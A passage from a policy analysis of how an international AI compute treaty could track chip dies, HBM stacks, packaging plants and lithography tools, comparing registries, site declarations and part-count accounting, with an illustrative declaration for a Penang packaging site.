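Chipmakers routinely ship dies abroad for packaging. For example, SK hynix's HBM4 base dies go from Taiwan to Korea, and some return to Taiwan inside finished stacks for packaging. An inspector therefore can't treat a shipment of unpackaged dies as suspicious just because it crosses a border.

If the country that exports the dies and the country that packages them both belong to the treaty, inspectors can compare their accounts. When one reports sending 100,000 dies and the other reports receiving 92,000, inspectors know which shipments to investigate. If the packaging country is outside the treaty, the dies are recorded as exports and may return as undeclared accelerators. A tool list has the same weakness, because a country that hasn't joined won't declare its steppers.

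*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays an unverified report that Korean HBM packaged in third countries was later diverted to China. Tracking steppers would be a poor way to detect such diversion, because a packaging plant needs the same machines whoever receives its products. The treaty body would need to match the dies and stacks that enter the plant with the packages that leave it, and then match those packages with the accelerators that arrive at data centres.

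Chips are hardest to observe between the plant and the data centre. Avellar describes estimating a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers, but this gives limited information while chips are being shipped or stored. On-site inspections are effective, though too expensive to use routinely. Records can also be false. CSIS cites a press investigation that found smugglers had copied serial numbers from servers already in China onto other servers to deceive inspectors. For goods that pass through a third country, inspectors would need to examine a sample of packages as well as the paperwork.

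### Interposers from an older chip factory

An older fab could make silicon interposers with a KrF scanner and stay off the narrow registry. At the scanner speed used earlier, exposing the wiring for 10,000 packages a month would take only about 14 hours, or at most 58 with four stitched masks.

A list of packaging lithography tools would add most to the narrow registry in this case. If the list covered any machine used for interposers, the fab would have to declare its KrF scanner, and inspectors would have a reason to visit. But that obligation depends on what the scanner prints, so the fab could leave it off the list by lying about its products. The wide registry would include the scanner regardless of what it printed.

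Site records would be more useful than either list. Interposer masks carry wiring but no transistors. The finished wafers go to a packaging plant, which needs one interposer for each package it starts. Inspectors who found more interposers than declared packages would have good reason to look for missing dies.

A hidden source of interposers is also useless by itself, because the state would still need unrecorded processor dies and memory. Good records of dies and memory would therefore limit what it could build, even if inspectors never found the older fab.

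### How far existing stocks limit the gap

The main reply to all these worries is that nobody can make a new leading-edge die without a front-end scanner. If inspectors monitor every such scanner, a state can build undeclared accelerators only from dies that already exist, and it will eventually run out. In the simplest case the limit is

undeclared accelerators ≤ packaging yield × the smaller of (hidden dies / 2) and (hidden stacks / 8)

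The dies that TSMC made for Huawei show how large such a stock can be. With 13 million HBM stacks available, the number of dies limits production. At a packaging yield of 75 percent, 2 million dies are enough for 750,000 of the 910C accelerators, and 2.9 million are enough for nearly 1.1 million. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C has about 0.8 times the computing power of an H100, an NVIDIA accelerator from 2022, while the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly measured about 0.6 when running models. The whole stock was therefore equivalent to between 450,000 and 860,000 H100s.

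That stock is only 2 to 4 percent of the computing power Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to ship in 2026, but it is two to four times the size of xAI's Colossus. In early 2025, CSIS described Colossus, with its 200,000 H100s, as the world's largest AI computing cluster. A treaty meant to prevent a few large training runs would have to account for a stock of that size.

Ordinary inventories may be even larger. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or about 1.9 million H100s a month. If dies typically waited a month for packaging, those waiting when the treaty took effect would have more than twice the computing power of Huawei's entire stock from TSMC. Most would belong to companies that don't intend to hide them, but inspectors would still have to count them to get a reliable starting figure.

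Stockpiles can also grow while governments negotiate. Samsung's 7 million memory stacks in December 2024 were enough for 875,000 910Cs before packaging losses, and that was with less than a month's notice. A treaty would probably take much longer to agree, which would give any state that expected to want more accelerators later time to store dies and memory. Today's stockpiles therefore don't limit how large the gap could become.

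Once the treaty was in force, the stocks would shrink as companies used them. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's TSMC dies to run out within nine months, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stored HBM in 2026. If both are right, the best-known stockpile will have lasted only about two years.

The reply is weaker when the accelerators don't need leading-edge dies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC makes the processor for Huawei's Ascend 950PR in a 7-nanometre-class process without EUV, and that Huawei is aiming for about 750,000 units in 2026. The narrow registry would cover this production through SMIC's immersion scanners if it included older models. Patel and colleagues say ASML's NXT:1980 series can make 7-nanometre-class logic and that some SMIC plants may still buy it.

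The memory account would also miss the 950PR if it covered only HBM. Huawei calls the chip's memory a proprietary form of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the memory used in phones. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and in a purported photograph the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. Epoch AI estimates that the 950PR makes up half of Huawei's 2026 output, so inspectors who relied on missing HBM stacks to find undeclared accelerators could overlook a very large number, although the account of processor dies would still include them.

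Much older processes are a smaller concern. A fab can make 65-nanometre chips with dry ArF scanners, which the narrow registry would not cover, but these chips have roughly 2 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 113 million in SMIC's newest process. Matching one modern die would take more than fifty times as much silicon and far more electricity. A determined state could still use such chips, but they would be a very inefficient way to build a large data centre.

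More seriously, listing a scanner doesn't show which chips it prints. Making 750,000 950PRs in a year takes 1.5 million dies of about 400 square millimetres. Around 140 fit on a wafer, so at an assumed yield of 40 percent SMIC would need about 2,200 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, so the dies would take less than 4 percent of it. SMIC could divert that much capacity from phone chips without adding a scanner, and the registry would still be accurate. Inspectors would need the fab's wafer and die records to detect the change.

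## How a treaty could cover packaging

Export-control lists already define many of the machines and parts that a treaty might cover. The strictest American lithography entries leave out every i-line packaging tool, but a much weaker entry includes most of them. Since 2024 the United States has also controlled packaging through restrictions on memory, etching equipment and packaging companies. A treaty could adapt some of these methods.

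### Lithography thresholds in current export controls

The main American thresholds are in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, a December 2024 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Its strictest entry covers any stepper or scanner with a wavelength below 193 nanometres, which includes EUV. It covers a machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or longer only if the machine has a resolution of 45 nanometres or finer and an overlay error of at most 1.50 nanometres between layers printed on the same machine. A second entry, with more lenient licensing, covers overlay errors up to 2.40 nanometres.

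Under the rule, resolution is 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture. The aperture can't exceed 1 when light reaches the wafer through air, so the best possible resolution is 91 nanometres for i-line, 62 for KrF and 48 for dry ArF, all above the 45-nanometre limit. An ArF immersion scanner with an aperture of 1.35 reaches 36 nanometres. ASML's XT:260 has a calculated resolution of 261 nanometres and an overlay of 35, far above both limits. These entries therefore resemble the narrow front-end registry, except that they omit immersion scanners with looser overlay.

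The Netherlands and Japan have their own controls, also aimed at immersion scanners. According to Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, the three governments reportedly agreed in January 2023 to restrict lithography tools above certain performance thresholds but never published the details. The American rule exempts exporters in countries with equivalent controls, which gives all three governments a reason to keep their thresholds close. If the Dutch and Japanese lists use the same formula and 45-nanometre limit, they also exclude i-line tools, but the treaty's drafters should still check both for separate packaging entries.

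The weaker American entry, 3B991, covers steppers and scanners that print patterns finer than 2.5 micrometres or use a wavelength below 400 nanometres, so it includes every i-line stepper. It also covers lasers that write patterns finer than 2.5 micrometres directly on wafers, but it exempts contact and proximity mask aligners. The bureau controls these machines only for anti-terrorism reasons, and controls for that reason alone don't create a licence requirement for China.

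Some Chinese chipmakers face tighter limits, because the 2024 rule can require a licence to send them foreign-made 3B991 equipment if it contains even one chip made with American tools. But the rule generally exempts companies that ship from Japan and most EU countries, where several of the main packaging toolmakers are based.

Governments used to control i-line steppers more strictly. The main lithography entry in a British list from the 1990s, *3B Test, Inspection and Production Equipment*, covered steppers with a wavelength below 400 nanometres, which included the i-line machines that printed advanced chips at the time. A treaty that registered i-line steppers now would bring back an old threshold after the machines had spread to thousands of ordinary users.

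### What the United States added for memory and packaging

The December 2024 rule also controls HBM itself, covering any stack with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of area. A stack measuring 11 by 11 millimetres exceeds that threshold above 242 gigabytes per second, and HBM4E is expected to have a connection of 4.1 terabytes per second, about 17 times as much. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* gives the threshold as 3.3, but in the rule 3.3 is the upper limit for a licence exception.

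Once a packaging plant has joined the memory to a processor, the HBM entry no longer applies, and the bureau classifies the whole package by its computing performance. A treaty body that copied these definitions would need to record the change at the packaging plant. Otherwise, it could subtract 8 stacks from its HBM count without adding the accelerator that contains them to its accelerator count.

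The rule's strictest controls on packaging equipment apply to etchers. One entry covers machines that etch through-silicon vias at more than 7 micrometres a minute, with depth varying by at most 2 percent and holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. The vias in Lau and colleagues' interposer, 10 micrometres wide and 105 deep, are just over that ratio. Another entry covers etchers that expose the buried ends of the vias after grinding, if they can correct for uneven wafer thickness and detect when to stop. The rule also covers design software for packages that contain several chips.

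Other packaging equipment falls under the weaker 3B991 entry. That entry covers machines for processing the backs of wafers thinner than 100 micrometres, which fits HBM because its dies are about 31 micrometres thick. It also covers some bonders with a placement accuracy finer than 10 micrometres, but only those designed for "hybrid integrated circuits", an older term for circuits assembled from separate parts. A treaty would need to update that wording to cover HBM bonders.

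The most useful precedent for a treaty is a licence exception in the same rule. It lets American and allied companies send some less advanced HBM to packaging plants in China. If a company from outside the United States and its allies owns the plant, the plant has to send the finished chips back, and the exporter has to check that they contain as many stacks as it shipped. If the counts differ by more than 1 percent, the exporter has to stop further shipments until it resolves the discrepancy. If it can't, it has 60 days to report the discrepancy to the bureau.

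A treaty would have to adapt this method because packaging destroys some stacks. If 3 percent of packages fail and the plant throws them away, the count will be about 3 percent short even if nobody has stolen anything. The plant would have to return or store failed packages so that inspectors could count the stacks inside. At a volume of 3.6 million stacks, the 1 percent margin would also allow 36,000 to go missing, enough for 4,500 accelerators before packaging losses.

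### The list of approved packaging companies

In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that covers companies that package chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is meant to stop customers from getting foundries to make controlled processors by lying about the processors' performance, as happened with the dies TSMC made for Huawei.

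According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, the foundry rule applies to processors and other logic chips made with 16/14-nanometre or finer processes. To export one without a licence, a foundry needs a trusted company to attest that the chip is below the performance limits. That company can be an approved or authorised chip designer, an approved outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT), or the foundry itself if it packages the chip.

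The attestation relies partly on a transistor count. The limit is roughly 30 to 40 billion, depending on the year of export and whether the package contains HBM. SMIC's newest process, as noted earlier, fits 113 million transistors in a square millimetre, so 30 billion need about 265 square millimetres. A packaging company can measure the dies it receives, so it can spot a large processor that a customer has described as a small one.

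Since April 2025, according to Wilcox, the United States has required a licence for an advanced chip that goes through an unapproved packager. It does not approve packagers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. According to CSIS, TSMC has reportedly stopped sending chips to plants in China even when an approved company owns them.

The list provides the bureau with names and reports, but not a count of packages. It also depends on companies to report honestly and on the bureau to check them, and CSIS says the bureau has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports. A treaty body could reuse the approval process, but it would need its own inspectors and production records to find out what an approved plant had made.

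### AMD's permanent licence to Tongfu

Export rules apply when something crosses a border or changes hands, so they can do little about technology a company transferred years ago. AMD's sale of its packaging plants to Tongfu Microelectronics is an example.

In 2016, affiliates of Tongfu paid AMD about $371 million for 85 percent of the Suzhou and Penang plants, and China's national chip investment fund supplied roughly three-quarters of the money. The joint ventures that run the plants can't transfer their licence to another company, but it is irrevocable and continues even if AMD sells its remaining 15 percent. At the time, American officials regarded packaging as routine work, and the government committee that examines foreign investments didn't review the sale.

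The approved list came nine years later. It keeps Tongfu's plants from giving the attestations that help foundries avoid a licence, but it doesn't take away the technology or the machines. Wilcox found no public filing showing whether Tongfu had used AMD's technology for other customers. Sanctions would also hurt AMD, which bought $1.5 billion of services from the joint ventures in the first nine months of 2025.

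A treaty could require Malaysia and China to declare what the plants do, regardless of who owns the technology or when the machines arrived. This is the main advantage of a rule that covers sites rather than sales.

### Proposals made in 2026

Fedasiuk and Torres propose defining controlled lithography tools by wavelength, aperture, overlay and immersion capability, and having the United States refuse exports to China by default. This would make it harder for a buyer to get a capable scanner by claiming that it will be used for older chips. Their proposal targets tools that can produce advanced chips after refurbishment, so it would extend the controls to older immersion scanners but not to packaging steppers.

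The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban the sale and servicing of critical chipmaking tools for China, including immersion scanners. It would first give allied governments time to adopt matching controls. Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* reports that Dutch officials still had reservations about the bill in mid-2026, even as the Netherlands joined an American-led supply-chain alliance.

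On packaging, Wilcox asks whether the United States should deny approved status to companies that hold irrevocable licences to American technology. Tongfu is already ineligible because its parent is Chinese, so such a rule would mainly affect future deals with companies from other countries. None of these proposals would create a register of i-line packaging tools.

### Registering every packaging lithography tool

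A full register would have to define packaging tools by what they can do, because owners could misreport what a stepper prints. If it copied the 400-nanometre limit in 3B991, it would cover every i-line, KrF and ArF machine. It would still need separate entries for mask aligners and direct-imaging tools.

That would bring in many people who have nothing to do with accelerators. NIST's *NanoFab Tool* describes an ASML PAS 5500 i-line stepper at a US government research facility that prints 280-nanometre features on anything from small fragments to 200-millimetre wafers. Makers of image sensors, LEDs, power chips and displays would have to register similar machines.

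The office would need the toolmakers' sales records, including those of China's AMIES, because it would otherwise have to rely on owners to come forward. But many steppers have changed hands since their makers sold them. Buyers can also conceal their identities by using other companies. CSIS's industry sources said several Chinese chipmakers had used networks of shell and partner companies to deceive American exporters.

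Most errors in the register would be innocent. The world has roughly 1,400 packaging steppers, by the earlier estimate. If companies failed to report the sale, move or scrapping of 2 percent of them each year, the office would have 28 discrepancies to investigate. A hidden programme making 10,000 accelerators a month might add two more.

### Setting a threshold for field size, overlay and throughput

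A threshold could reduce the number of registered machines. For example, the treaty could require registration only for machines that expose at least 1,700 square millimetres at once (about twice the standard field), align layers to within 0.5 micrometres, and process at least 4 square metres an hour. The XT:260 would qualify because it exposes twice the required area, aligns layers much more precisely, and processes about 19 square metres an hour.

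Other machines are harder to classify. Nikon lists a panel machine with a resolution of 1 micrometre, an overlay within 0.3 micrometres and a speed of 50 panels an hour, or about 13 square metres an hour with panels of 510 by 515 millimetres. But the machine uses direct imaging, which writes the pattern without a mask, so it has no exposure field in the ordinary sense. A rule based on field size would not cover it unless the treaty had a separate rule for direct imaging.

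The threshold would also miss second-hand front-end i-line steppers because their fields are smaller, even though these steppers, unlike Nikon's machine, can print the fine wiring of a silicon interposer. But it could cover some of the large-field machines that print displays, and Ushio's substrate steppers, many of which help make parts for PCs and phones.

Overlay does little to distinguish packaging plants from other users. *OEM* describes a Beta Squared machine in a shared laboratory that prints 1.25-micrometre lines with an overlay of about 0.3 micrometres, close to the figures for Nikon's panel machine. The laboratory machine accepts only 150-millimetre wafers, so wafer or panel size would be a better way to exclude it.

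A throughput limit is a poor way to find a hidden plant. A machine could process just under 4 square metres, or about 57 standard wafers, an hour. Running 80 percent of the month, it could print about 3,300 interposer wafers at ten exposures each, enough for some 53,000 packages. A company could also buy a slower machine and upgrade it later. The American rule addresses this problem for advanced scanners by controlling equipment that raises their throughput by more than 1 percent.

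The treaty's members would have to keep revising the thresholds, which could be difficult if every change needed unanimous approval. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a paper by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes this problem in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group of more than forty states. Wassenaar has limited ability to adopt new controls because it works by consensus and Russia is a member.

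### Declaring packaging and HBM sites

A site rule could start with four activities: printing interposers or bridges for accelerators, making or exposing vias in DRAM for HBM, stacking the DRAM dies, and joining processors to HBM. Any plant that did one of these, or had installed a line to do so, would have to declare its lithography machines, etchers, plating tools, grinders, bonders and testers.

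This would cover an older fab that printed interposers with a KrF scanner, but not a university laboratory or an LED factory. A plant that also made other products would still have to let inspectors see some of that work. Operators would worry about trade secrets, so the treaty could limit inspectors to the relevant rooms, machine logs and material records unless they found a discrepancy.

Inspectors would visit fewer places, but more often. Suppose there were 40 such sites and two inspectors spent three days at each every month. That would take 2,880 inspector-days a year. If the 1,400 packaging steppers were spread across 350 plants, sending two inspectors to each plant for three days a year would take 2,100. These assumptions are only illustrative, but a full tool register could take nearly as much inspection time while providing far less information about accelerator production.

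The site rule fails if a government builds a plant and doesn't declare it. Toolmakers' records then become important, especially for HBM bonders and via etchers, which have fewer unrelated uses than steppers. Satellite images, substrate purchases and missing processor dies could provide other evidence. At a declared plant, inspectors can check production without the toolmakers' records.

### Counting parts without listing tools

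A treaty could count dies, memory stacks and packages, rather than machines, as they move between fabs, packaging plants and data centres. The balance described earlier would then reveal any missing parts. The HBM licence exception shows that governments can ask companies to compare shipments in this way, although it applies only to a limited group of products.

This rule affects almost no unrelated users. It doesn't depend on toolmakers, but it depends heavily on the fabs and memory makers. If SMIC left some of its dies out of its records and CXMT did the same with its memory, both sets of records could balance while a hidden plant built accelerators from the unrecorded parts. Counting declared parts wouldn't reveal that plant, though the discovery of an undeclared machine might.

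| | Every tool | Tools above a threshold | Declared sites | Parts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | All packaging lithography, and much front-end lithography if defined by wavelength | Mostly fast, large-field machines | All key tools at relevant sites | None |
| Unrelated users | Sensors, LEDs, power chips, displays, laboratories | Mainly displays and PC substrates | Other products at the same sites | Very few |
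| Inspection cost | High, with many small sites | Moderate | High per site, but few sites | Moderate, with frequent counts |
| Need for toolmakers' records | Very high | High | Mainly for finding undeclared sites | Almost none |
| Need for Chinese cooperation | AMIES and every owner | Makers and owners of listed tools | Access to packaging and HBM plants | Records from SMIC, CXMT and packaging plants |
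| How failure would show | Many small errors that are hard to interpret | Often it wouldn't, because slower tools are legal | Unexplained orders, buildings or parts | A gap in the accounts, unless nobody recorded the parts |

### A sample declaration, from announcement to inspection

TF-AMD, the joint venture that runs the former AMD plant in Penang, is a useful test case. In 2022 it announced a new 2 billion ringgit (about $454 million) site at Batu Kawan. The example below uses the real site and owners, but the accelerator line, tools and production figures are invented. Wilcox doesn't report that Batu Kawan packages accelerators.

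| Item | What the operator declares | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Location, floor plan and stage of construction | Batu Kawan, Penang, in operation |
| Owner | Operator and ultimate parent | TF-AMD, Tongfu Microelectronics (China) |
| Activity | Any of the four activities, current or planned | Joining processors to HBM |
| Lithography | Maker, serial number, light source and largest wafer or panel | 3 i-line steppers, 300 mm |
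| Other key tools | Type, maker and serial number | 12 bonders, 2 plating lines, 40 testers |
| Parts received this quarter | Number and supplier | 62,000 dies, 248,000 stacks, 31,000 interposers |
| Packages this quarter | Good and failed | 28,500 good, 1,500 failed |
| Stock at quarter's end | Number of each part | 2,000 dies, 8,000 stacks, 1,000 interposers |

If the treaty had been in force in 2022, Malaysia would have filed a short notice soon after the announcement, giving the site's location, owner and planned activities. If TF-AMD planned only ordinary PC processors, Malaysia would have stated that in the notice, and the site would have stayed outside the full declaration unless the plans changed. Malaysia has no security review for foreign investment, so the notice might have been the government's first detailed record of what the company planned to do there.

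Suppose TF-AMD then decided to add an accelerator line. Inspectors would visit before the machines arrived and compare the rooms with the floor plan. The operator would report each key tool's serial number on delivery, and the toolmaker would report the same number. If the operator listed three steppers but the makers had shipped four, inspectors would ask where the fourth was. It might be in a warehouse awaiting installation, or at an undeclared site.

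Before production began, inspectors would count the parts in stock, of which there are none in this example. At the end of the first quarter, they would compare the declaration with the plant's records. The plant started 30,000 packages with two dies and eight stacks each, which used 60,000 dies and 240,000 stacks. The declared stock accounts for the remaining parts.

Suppose inspectors find all 2,000 dies in storage but only 4,000 stacks. The missing 4,000 are 1.6 percent of those received, above the 1 percent limit in the American licence exception. Extra failed packages can't explain the gap, because they would have used dies too. The plant may have damaged loose stacks without recording the loss, or someone may have sent the stacks elsewhere. Inspectors would examine the scrap and shipping records, and the plant would receive no more HBM until it had explained the difference.

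### Choosing a rule for a treaty with or without China

If China joined the treaty and allowed regular inspections, declaring sites would be the best choice. Inspectors could visit SJ Semiconductor, CXMT and the other relevant plants and compare their production with the dies coming from SMIC. They wouldn't need AMIES's complete sales history to check the declared plants, though it would help them look for hidden ones. Declarations should include counts of parts, as in the Batu Kawan example, because a list of tools alone isn't enough to judge output.

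If China joined but refused to let foreigners examine its production lines, counting parts would be more practical. Inspectors could count dies as they left SMIC, seal containers of memory and check finished packages without seeing how the plants made them. This would work only if inspectors could trust the counts at the fabs and memory plants. If China kept them out of those places too, it could leave parts out of the records.

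If China stayed outside the treaty, members could still declare their own sites, count the dies and HBM they exported, and require reports on sales of HBM bonders and via etchers to non-members. None of this would measure what China made for itself. A register of packaging lithography tools would help little with this, because Chinese companies can buy steppers from AMIES. IAPS says China has already matched foreign equipment in packaging and testing, so even a ban on foreign tools would have less effect there than in front-end lithography. American officials need the Chinese state's permission to inspect plants in China, and they would be unlikely to get more access if China stayed out of the treaty than if it joined.

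A threshold register would make sense if future accelerators needed very large interposers with submicron wiring and only a few companies could make suitable machines. The XT:260 could become such a machine, but only if second-hand steppers, KrF scanners and smaller bridges were no longer workable alternatives. All the suppliers would also have to belong to the treaty or follow the same rule.

Registering every packaging lithography tool would be the best choice only if governments believed that a state was hiding large stocks of dies and HBM, leaving packaging as the last step they could detect. They would also need records from every toolmaker, including AMIES, and enough inspectors to check thousands of machines, most of them unrelated to AI. Even then, they would do better to register bonders first, because bonders have fewer ordinary uses and a state can't assemble its hidden parts without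 them.
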